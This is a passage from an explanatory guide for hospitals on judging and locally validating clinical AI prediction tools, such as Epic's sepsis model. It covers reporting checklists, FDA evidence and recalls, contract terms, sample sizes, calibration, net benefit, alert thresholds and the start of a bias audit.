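Using billing codes to identify ill patients can make a tool look better than it is. Hospitals assign the codes after a stay, largely for payment, and some ill patients never receive the right one. If 640 of 800 ill patients have the code and the tool flags 544 of them, its measured sensitivity is 85%. If it flags only 64 of the 160 without the code, its true sensitivity is 76%, and the developer would also count those 64 correct alerts as false. Codes are also a poor guide to when an illness began, so a claim that the tool gives "six hours' warning" needs a more reliable time of onset. The developer should have had clinicians review a sample of patient records, including some without the code.

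An unusual mix of patients makes the task too easy. In a case-control study, researchers select one group known to be ill and another known to be well. If they compare large brain bleeds with normal scans, the study doesn't test the tool on the small bleeds and old injuries that confuse radiologists. Using equal numbers of ill and well patients also inflates the PPV. With that mix, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% give a PPV of 89%, compared with 15% at the invented hospital. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found that 63 of the 368 with a reported study design had used a case-control study.

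Missing subgroup results can conceal a serious weakness, and so can percentages reported without counts. The median study in that review had 300 participants. If 30 of them were ill and six of those were over 80, a tool that found five of the six would have a sensitivity of 83% in that age group. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to nearly 100%, so the result would be almost useless for judging how well the tool works in older patients. The developer should give the number of ill patients and missed cases in each group.

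### Using PROBAST+AI, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI

TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI list what researchers should report about a study. TRIPOD+AI is for models that predict an illness or outcome, so it suits the invented hospital's risk score. STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a tool's answer with a reference such as an expert panel's reading of a scan. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the protocol for STARD-AI, reports that researchers had published much of the evidence on diagnostic algorithms without a reporting standard specific to AI. Older studies will therefore omit many of the listed items.

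PROBAST+AI is for judging whether a study's methods are likely to have distorted its results. It has 16 questions on how the developer built the model and 18 on how it evaluated the model, as *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* sets out. A buyer mainly needs the second set. The questions fall into four domains, which *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* describes:

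| Domain | What it covers | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Where the data came from and whether they are representative | Unusual case mix |
| Predictors | How researchers defined the inputs, and whether they are available when staff would use the tool | Late inputs |
| Outcome | How and when researchers established who was ill | Reliance on billing codes |
| Analysis | Sample size, missing data, validation method and leakage | Patients in both training and test data |

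A hospital can use the checklists in this order:

1. Go through TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI, write down where the developer reports each item, and ask for whatever is missing.
2. Have two people answer the PROBAST+AI questions separately and then settle their differences.
3. Use PROBAST+AI's applicability items to compare the study's patients, inputs and outcome with the sentence on intended use.

In *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a high risk of bias in one domain was enough to rate the whole evaluation as high risk. But an answer of "no information" doesn't mean "no". *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the original PROBAST because many older studies reported so little that the AI version would mostly have measured missing information, not demonstrated bias. A buyer has an advantage over the reviewers because it can ask the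 developer about each "no information" answer.

A developer can fully report a badly designed study, so a complete reporting checklist does not show that the study is good. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026) mapped 46 frameworks, most of them reporting guidelines, and found that only 11.4% called for validation that matched the intended use.

### What the public evidence on authorised devices contains

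In the United States, a buyer can check the developer's account against the summary that the FDA publishes for most devices, though these summaries often lack basic information. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, found that only 25 of 692 summaries (3.6%) included race or ethnicity. Published clinical validation data can also be missing. According to MedTech Dive, a 2024 *Nature Medicine* article found none for 226 of 521 AI devices authorised from 1995 to 2022, about 43%.

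Reporting has since improved from a low level. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of their summaries, 15.5% included race or ethnicity and 43.5% included sex.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers the public records of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The records described a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), recorded that none had been done for 218, and had no information either way for 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 used past data, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. The records did not give the design of the other 259. Only 183 devices had a published sensitivity, and only 117 had results by age group.

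In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) report that 130 of 519 summaries from 2021 to 2025, or 25%, contained evidence on fairness, mostly results by subgroup. The share falls to about 12% if it includes the 586 summaries they had excluded for containing nothing relevant to fairness or their five other criteria. Among the 519, the share rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

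The newest count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), linked only 34 of the devices authorised by 5 December 2025 to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life, as their main measure. The title overstates the finding, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries. They would have missed any trial that a summary did not cite, including many that began after authorisation. A buyer should therefore search trial registers and medical journals for the product's name before concluding that nobody has tested it.

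European buyers have less published clinical evidence to check than US buyers. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, examined 36 tools that analyse eye images, 35 of them approved in the EU. Only the FDA had published the clinical evidence behind its approvals. Seven tools had no peer-reviewed evidence. Of the 131 studies of the other tools, just over a third were independent of the manufacturer and 27% reported which version of the model they had tested.

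All these reviews cover only public evidence. A developer may have given the FDA or a notified body good evidence that never appeared in a summary. If so, it should be able to show a buyer the same evidence.

### What recalls add

A recall is a company's removal or correction of a faulty product, so recalled software may stay in use after an update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recall events, 43.4% of which came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of company, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it.

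A later study makes that link less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. Hardware mattered more, with companies having recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only products.

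A buyer should search for the product in the recall database and, if it has been recalled, ask the developer what went wrong and which version fixed it. Finding no recalls is only mildly reassuring, because a company cannot recall a tool for missed cases that nobody has noticed.

### What to demand in the model card and the contract

The model card describes the tool as it is now, and the contract obliges the developer to keep that description true. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, voluntary guidance from 2025 that the main American hospital accreditor helped to write, advises hospitals to ask how the developer tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will validate or adjust the tool on a sample like the hospital's own patients. It recommends a model card for collecting the answers. A buyer can turn that advice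 into specific terms:

| Subject | In the model card | In the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Hospitals, dates, numbers of ill and well patients, how the developer selected them and how it established who was ill | The full validation report |
| Subgroups | Missed cases and false alerts by age, sex, race or ethnicity and language, with counts | New results for every version |
| Versions | The version tested and the date of the test | Written notice before any change, and time to test the new version before it goes live |
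| Audit | Any independent evaluations | The right to have an outside expert inspect test results, error reports and complaints |
| Local testing | Required inputs, their units and the recommended threshold | Access before final payment, the score for every patient, and permission to share the results |

The audit clause in the Joint Commission guidance covers only whether a developer complies with the data use agreement. A hospital that copies this clause could inspect how the developer stores patient records but not how often the tool fails.

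Hospitals need every patient's score because a list of alerts shows results at only one threshold. If the hypothetical hospital decided that 3,920 false alerts were too many, it could use the scores to work out how many ill patients a higher threshold would miss.

Notice of new versions matters most when the FDA has given the developer advance permission to change the device. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, 28 had this permission. The contract should also state who pays if the tool needs adjusting. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe bleeding after childbirth. Its AUROC was 0.60 when researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, and refitting it to local data raised this to 0.75.

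### If the developer refuses

A developer can reasonably refuse to share model code that it wants to keep secret, or patient records from its testing that privacy law prevents it from handing over. Neither reason justifies withholding the number of ill patients in the test or the number the tool missed in each age group. The hospital can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, or propose that an independent statistician examine the data and report only the totals.

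A refusal will be harder to challenge once HTI-5 ends the federal disclosure rule for health record software on 28 December 2026. The hospital still has several options:

- **Look for public evidence.** Kavishwar and Lotter (2026), in *FDA AI Search*, describe a website for searching the FDA's summaries of more than 1,200 authorised AI devices by clinical need. It uses a language model to extract the details, so a buyer should check them in the original summary. The search may also turn up a competitor with better evidence.
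- **Ask current users.** Another hospital may have tested the same version and be free to share its missed cases and false alerts.
- **Buy with others.** A small hospital can join a purchasing group that makes the model card and contract terms a condition for every bidder.
- **Make the purchase depend on a local test.** The developer provides temporary access, the hospital runs the tool on past records, and neither side is bound until the results are in.

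A local test can replace much, but not all, of the missing evidence on accuracy. The hypothetical hospital could measure sensitivity in its own patients without knowing how the developer trained the model, but it might have too few ill patients in some groups to judge the tool's performance there. It would also not know whether the next version would behave the same way.

If the developer refuses both the evidence and the test, the hospital should not buy the tool for decisions about patients. It should keep its request and the reply. An American hospital that already uses the tool may need these records to show that it made reasonable efforts to look for discrimination. Other hospitals considering the product will also want to know what the developer refused to provide.

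## Validating the tool on local patients

Once the developer has given temporary access, the hospital can run the tool on past patients' records, without affecting anyone's care, and compare its output with what those patients turned out to have. The comparison shows whether the developer's figures of 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity hold for this hospital's patients, and it provides the data for setting an alert threshold.

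### Why accuracy changes between sites

The mix of patients greatly affects a model's test results, because it is easier to tell ill patients from healthy ones than from others who are nearly as ill. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, an American health system. Its AUROC was 0.89 over all 198,494 visits, but 68% of those visits were by emergency patients who went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The higher figure would mislead a hospital that planned to use the model only on admitted patients.

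The PPV also falls where fewer patients are ill. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Developers can check its results only in patients who also had an echocardiogram, the expensive scan that confirms the diagnosis. Doctors mostly order that scan when they already suspect heart disease, so the PPV in this group will probably be higher than the PPV among everyone who has an electrocardiogram.

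Equipment and data formats can also differ. Joshi and colleagues describe a silent trial in which software for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants became less accurate. The infants' ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys, and the data format all differed from those in the development data.

Recording habits determine which inputs the tool has. The second version of Epic's sepsis model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, so its coverage depends on how quickly a hospital takes and processes blood. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For this reason, they had to leave out 9.8% of sepsis cases at one system and 30.1% at another, the University of Michigan. At Michigan, they set the threshold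 so that the model found 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases.

How a hospital treats patients affects both a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. If a model uses antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, it will raise more false alerts where doctors prescribe antibiotics freely. Prompt treatment can also prevent the event a tool predicts, so a correct warning at a hospital with good care may look like a false alert in the records.

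### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971, of which 843 involved sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%. An alert could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but the model identified only 183 of them.

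Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

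Later tests of the first version mostly agreed with Michigan's. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined results from 11 sites and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. Nine of those sites belonged to one hospital network, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers who studied that network suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

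*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours of an alert at two Houston emergency departments. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. In response to a 2024 study, Epic said that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published good effects on patients (quoted in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). That is possible, since the benefit of an alert depends on what staff do with it, but a hospital that wants those benefits would have to copy the workflow as well as the software.

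Epic released the second version in 2022. It is a different type of model, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. It did clearly better than the first version at all four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, although the results still varied:

| Version and setting | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 | – | – |
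| First, University of Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| First, nine networked hospitals | 0.54–0.72 | – | – |
| First, two Houston emergency departments, within six hours | – | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Second, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 13–26% |
| Second, Mass General Brigham, threshold of 9 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more patients or receive far more alerts than it expected.

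All four health systems had trained the model on their own records, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement holds for the version that Epic supplies before local training. Staff could also see the model's alerts during the study. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would have made the alert appear correct. Mass General Brigham avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, and its AUROC was within the same range. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations still used the first. A hospital reading a study of "the Epic sepsis model" should check which version was tested.

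### Setting up the test

**The invented hospital should test the tool on consecutive recent patients.** It should include every adult whose first blood results arrived in the emergency department between two fixed dates, even those who went home, died early or had missing results, because the tool will be used on such patients too. If the tool cannot score an ill patient, the hospital should count that patient as missed. Both dates should fall after the last major change to the laboratory or record system. If the tool has already been live, it is safer to use records from before its introduction, since its alerts may have changed how staff treated and recorded patients.

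**The hospital should define the outcome independently of the tool.** The people who decide which patients were ill should not see the scores. Reviewing thousands of records by hand is rarely practical, so the hospital can apply a fixed electronic rule to all of them and have two clinicians check a random sample. The sample must include patients whom the tool did not flag, and it should be fairly large. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 records, but even if the rule is right in all 35, its true error rate could be as high as 8%. In a test with 196 ill patients and 9,604 others, wrongly labelling just 1% of the others as ill would add 96 false cases.

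The choice of sepsis definition can change the result considerably. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores for the same visits gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three recognised definitions. The time of onset matters too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read about real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most. A tool that gives three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 might therefore be four hours late for the decision it is meant to support.

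**The hospital should test the tool using only the data available at prediction time.** A blood sample taken at 10:00 may not produce a visible result until 11:15, so the tool shouldn't be given that result at 10:00. The period over which scores are counted can also change the results. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the first version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 and a sensitivity of 79% when they counted every score up to discharge, but only 0.62 and 38% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had begun tests or treatment before the patient met those criteria, so the hospital should also repeat the analysis using only scores from before the first such order.

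Many tools recalculate their scores every few minutes, so the hospital must also decide what counts as one prediction. It can check whether the tool ever flagged a patient before the illness began, or whether each score was right about the next few hours. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four systems that tested Epic's second version, the PPV was 25% when researchers counted by hospital visit and 4% when they checked each score against the next four hours. The invented hospital plans to act once, when the first blood results arrive, so it should use the score from that moment.

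The hospital should keep the same version of the tool throughout validation and record the model version, the threshold, the settings and how its data fields map to the tool's inputs. If the developer updates the model partway through, the results from before and after the update come from different tools.

**Evaluators should set pass marks before seeing any results.** Otherwise they may be tempted to decide that whatever the tool achieved is good enough. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) required 95% of the diagnoses that their system accepted without review to be correct. They applied this mark to the lower confidence limit, not the observed percentage, so a good result in a small sample would not be enough.

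Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend three possible verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose the invented hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80% and tests the tool on 196 ill patients:

| Ill patients found | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 88% | 83% to 92% | Pass |
| 157 | 80% | 75% to 86% | Inconclusive; test more patients |
| 137 | 70% | 64% to 76% | Fail |

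It should set similar thresholds for the number of daily alerts and for calibration, and decide in advance which subgroup results the bias audit will need.

### How many patients the test needs

The number of ill patients usually sets the limit. To estimate a proportion *s* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *d*².

Estimating a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or 196, ill patients. Since 2% of visits involve the illness, the hospital needs the records of about 9,800 visits. That is roughly three months of visits, and it would also be enough to estimate specificity to within about 0.6 percentage points. If 5% of the records are unusable, the hospital should start with about 10,300.

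Calibration needs its own calculation. The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), which is the number of ill patients divided by the number that the tool's predicted risks add up to. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give the standard error of its logarithm as

SE(log O/E) = √[(1 − φ) / (*N*φ)],

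where φ is the proportion of patients who are ill and *N* is the number of patients. For a standard error of 0.1, the invented hospital needs 0.98 / (0.02 × 0.1²), or 4,900 visits. If the true ratio is 1, the 95% confidence interval will run from about 0.82 to 1.22. The hospital could then detect a tool that predicts twice as many cases as occur, but not one that predicts 10% too many.

The test should include enough patients for every measure the hospital intends to use. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculated how many patients were needed to test a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. Estimating its O/E needed 423 patients, but checking whether its high and low predictions were too extreme needed 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. They treat the usual rules of thumb, at least 100 or 200 patients with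 the outcome and as many without it, as only a starting point. The invented hospital's 196 ill patients may therefore be too few for a full check of calibration.

A full year's records would include 800 ill patients, narrow the margin of error on sensitivity to about 2.5 percentage points and cover the winter. If the tool can process stored records automatically, the extra visits add little work apart from checking more diagnoses. A hospital with a fixed set of records can use the same formulas in reverse to calculate how precise its estimate will be.

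### Checking and correcting the predicted risks

The AUROC measures only discrimination, which is how well a tool ranks patients. Researchers often fail to check calibration. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found that only nine of 45 studies explicitly analyzed calibration.

The usual check is a calibration plot. The analyst sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into groups and plots each group's average prediction against the proportion who were ill. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, while points below it mean the tool overestimates risk. Small samples can make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. In simulations of 100 patients each by Riley and colleagues, the observed risk among patients with predictions below 5% ranged from about zero to 30%, even though the model was perfectly calibrated.

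Two numbers summarise the plot. They come from fitting a line on the log-odds scale, where logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x* / (1 − *x*):

logit(actual risk) = α + β × logit(predicted risk).

The ideal intercept α is 0, and the ideal slope β is 1. Analysts often estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1. A negative intercept then means predictions are too high overall. A slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme. For instance, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.8, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 85%, and a predicted risk of 2% to about 4%.

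A hospital can often correct these errors without building a new model. If the predictions are too high or too low by a similar amount throughout, the hospital changes only the model's intercept. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* reports making this correction to a model that predicts low blood sodium. The model had been trained on one patient with the condition for every four without it, but about 0.11% of the test population had the condition, so the uncorrected predictions would have been far too high.

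Suppose the invented hospital's tool predicts an average risk of 10% when only 2% of patients are ill. If the illness looks the same here as at the developer's sites and is simply rarer, the hospital can multiply each patient's predicted odds by

(0.02 / 0.98) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.184.

A prediction of 10% becomes 2%, and a prediction of 30% becomes about 7%. In practice, an analyst would estimate the correction from the local records instead of assuming that only the frequency of the illness differs.

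If the slope is also wrong, the analyst uses the fitted values of both α and β. In *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for in-hospital mortality*, a study of patients with lung disease, the slope at a new site was 0.883. Correcting the intercept and slope slightly reduced the prediction error but left the AUROC at 0.817 because the order of the scores stayed the same. If a tool ranks patients badly, as the earlier model of bleeding after childbirth did, analysts need to refit it by re-estimating how the inputs relate to the outcome.

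Recalibration also changes the meaning of the alert threshold. If the hospital has been raising alerts at a predicted risk of 30% and corrects the risks as above, it must lower the threshold to about 7% to flag the same patients. It should test the corrected tool on later records that it did not use for the correction. It should also get the developer's written agreement to the change, because a changed model may no longer be the version that the regulator authorised.

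Some tools produce scores that can't be read as probabilities. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 from Epic's sepsis model did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. A hospital using such a tool can calculate how often patients in each score range had the condition, and give clinicians a table of those rates instead.

### Net benefit

A tool can be accurate and still not be worth using. Net benefit puts true and false alerts on one scale:

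net benefit = TP/*N* − FP/*N* × *t*/(1 − *t*).

TP is the number of ill patients flagged, FP is the number of false alerts and *N* is the number of patients. The value *t* is the risk at which action becomes worthwhile. If clinicians would send a doctor at once to a patient with a 5% risk but not to one with a lower risk, *t* is 5%. They therefore accept up to 19 unnecessary assessments to reach one ill patient, so each false alert counts 1/19 as much as a true one.

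With 680 true and 3,920 false alerts over 40,000 visits, the invented hospital's net benefit at *t* = 5% is

0.017 − 0.098 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.012.

The tool's net benefit is equivalent to finding about 470 ill patients a year with no false alerts. This is better than flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, or flagging everybody, which has a net benefit of −0.032.

At *t* = 15%, clinicians accept fewer than six unnecessary assessments for each ill patient. The tool produces 5.8 false alerts for each true one, and its net benefit is

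0.017 − 0.098 × 0.15/0.85 = −0.0003,

or about zero. At this threshold, the alerts do as much harm as good. The tool and its accuracy are the same in both calculations. Only the clinicians' view of how much an unnecessary assessment matters has changed, so the hospital should ask them for *t* before it shows them the results.

Flagging nobody is a poor stand-in for current care, because nurses and doctors already find many ill patients. In the earlier example, staff did not yet suspect the illness in 128 of the 680 ill patients whom the tool flags. If only those 128 patients gain from an alert, and all 3,920 false alerts create extra work, the net benefit at *t* = 5% is about −0.002. The tool would be worthwhile only if clinicians were willing to act on risks as low as about 3%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the falsely flagged patients would have needed a quick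 assessment anyway, and an alert might also speed up care for patients whom staff already suspect are ill. Still, a hospital that leaves current care out of the calculation can greatly overestimate the tool's benefit.

### Choosing the alert threshold

The hospital does not have to use the developer's threshold. These illustrative results show how the invented hospital would have fared at others:

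| Threshold | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | False alerts | Alerts a day | Net benefit, *t* = 5% | Net benefit, *t* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 736 | 64 | 7,840 | 23.5 | 0.008 | −0.016 |
| Developer's | 680 | 120 | 3,920 | 12.6 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| High | 560 | 240 | 1,960 | 6.9 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Very high | 400 | 400 | 784 | 3.2 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

If clinicians choose a *t* of 5%, the developer's threshold is slightly better than the higher one. If they choose 15%, the tool is worthwhile at the higher threshold, even though it seemed useless at the developer's.

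Staff capacity may rule out the threshold with the greatest net benefit. If the department can assess only eight flagged patients a day, the developer's threshold would produce more alerts than staff could answer, and which ill patients were missed would depend on who was busy. The high threshold would keep alerts within that capacity and has only slightly less net benefit at *t* = 5%. But it would leave another 120 ill patients a year without an alert, so managers should weigh those missed alerts against the cost of more nursing time before accepting the high threshold.

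Daily averages can also hide busy periods. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that alerts were most frequent just after patients arrived. The hospital should therefore count alerts by hour and shift, including on its busiest evenings. Suppressing repeat alerts for the same patient, for example for eight hours, reduces interruptions but does not make the first alert more likely to be right.

A small change in the threshold can affect many patients. In one set of American diabetes records, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that moving the threshold changed the decision for up to 49.1% of patients. Whoever chooses the threshold should record the reasons, test the choice on later records and treat any further change as a new decision. At the University of Michigan, a hospital operations committee set the threshold for Epic's first version at 6, within the company's recommended range of 5 to 8, and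 the results there show that following the developer's recommendation is not enough.

### Whether every hospital must run its own test

Wong, Currey, Patel and their colleagues conclude that hospitals should validate Epic's tools locally before using them. The strongest evidence is that results varied between hospitals that might have expected similar ones. Within one network, the AUROC was 0.72 at one hospital and 0.54 at another.

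Alternatively, a shared testing centre or a network of hospitals could test each tool on a large, varied group of patients and publish the results. Individual hospitals would then rely on those results and check the tool regularly after introducing it. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) supports part of this approach. It calls for evaluation in proportion to risk, continuous evidence from routine use, and collaboration between health systems and professional societies. The association also presents its own hospital network as a place to develop and test such methods, so it has a stake in the idea.

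The case for shared testing is strongest for small hospitals. A hospital with 5,000 emergency visits a year, 2% of them by patients with the illness, would see 100 ill patients annually and need almost two years to reach 196. The developer might have replaced the model by then. A shared centre could collect enough cases in weeks and pay experts to review the diagnoses. It could also study patient groups that are rare at any single hospital.

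It would also avoid repeating the same work. Suppose one local validation takes analysts and clinicians 300 hours. If all 731 hospitals with Epic's second version carried out their own, they would spend about 219,000 hours. If each of the 95 organisations did it once, they would spend 28,500 hours, but some would miss differences between their own hospitals. One validation would take less than half the 650 hours a year that nurses at the invented hospital might spend on false alerts.

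Some tools perform about as well elsewhere as their developers report. Patel and colleagues found a combined AUROC of 0.79 for Epic's deterioration index, which warns that a patient may need intensive care, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. But results in individual groups of patients ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. A hospital cannot tell from a good average across hospitals where it falls in that range, and no outside centre can count the alerts that a given threshold will produce in that hospital's emergency department.

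The disagreement is partly about how large a local test has to be. A hospital can discover a serious failure with fewer than 196 ill patients. If a tool with a claimed sensitivity of 85% found only a third of the first 50 ill patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 46%, and the hospital could stop the test. The invented hospital sees 50 such patients in a little over three weeks. Sadatsafavi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a larger study would improve the decision about whether to use a model. For a COVID-19 model, their approach required far fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely.

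Shared centres could reasonably establish how well a tool ranks patients, using good diagnoses and enough people in each group, while every hospital checks what depends on its own data and staff. Each hospital would check whether the inputs arrive correctly, how many alerts the chosen threshold produces, whether the predicted risks match the number of ill patients, and what happened to a sample of those the tool missed. The small hospital could do this with one year's records. Its estimate of sensitivity would be imprecise, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, but good enough to tell 85% from 60%.

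Regular checks are necessary under either approach, because a result applies only to the version and conditions that the hospital tested. A new model version, a new laboratory analyser or a change in when doctors order blood tests can make that result out of date. But regular checks alone are a weaker safeguard, because patients treated before the first check bear the risk of any failure it finds. A hospital might reasonably accept that risk for a tool that reorders a list of routine appointments, but if the tool is used to decide who sees a doctor at once, the hospital should test it on the three weeks of old records first.

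## Auditing the tool for bias

A hospital can use the records from its local validation for the bias audit. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to evaluate bias on local data before deployment. For American hospitals, an audit is also the most direct way to meet the federal duty to look for discrimination.

The audit has seven steps. Their order matters because a faulty outcome or input can make the later comparison of errors meaningless.

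1. Name the harm that the hospital fears.
2. Choose the groups to compare, including combinations of groups.
3. Check whether the outcome label, the recorded fact that the tool predicts, means the same thing in every group.
4. Check whether the tool's inputs are equally accurate and complete in every group.
5. Compare the tool's errors between groups.
6. Find the cause of any gap.
7. Decide on a remedy and test it.

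### Naming the harm and choosing the groups

The word "bias" is too vague to test. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,520 papers and found that AI researchers use the word in conflicting senses. Some treat bias as a statistical setting to adjust, not as a harm. Instead of using the word, the invented hospital could write: "Ill patients who need an interpreter wait longer for a doctor because the tool flags fewer of them." Evaluators would then know to compare missed cases by language.

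The two main harms in triage are under-triage, rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage, rating them as more urgent. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports them separately because their consequences differ. Under-triage delays treatment for someone who is ill, while over-triage can lead to needless tests and takes staff away from other patients. A single accuracy figure for each patient group would combine the two.

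The hospital should start with groups that already receive worse care. The same audit cites studies of emergency departments that found triage differed by sex, race, ethnicity, primary language and insurance. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, a study of software that detects a form of heart disease, compared racial and ethnic groups because earlier research had found disparities in who receives the diagnosis.

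An audit can also compare the tool's disparities with those in existing care. If nurses at the invented hospital already miss illness more often in patients who need an interpreter than in those who don't, a tool with a smaller gap could be an improvement. However, *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) found that a model that reads chest X-rays had larger gaps in missed diagnoses between demographic groups than board-certified radiologists, for all three findings compared.

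Combinations of groups matter because a tool can work acceptably for women overall and for Black patients overall but fail Black women. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, cites chest X-ray research that found larger gaps at such intersections. But two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so the invented hospital's 800 ill patients a year would give an average of only 20 per combination. The hospital should therefore choose a few combinations in advance and treat results for the rest as exploratory.

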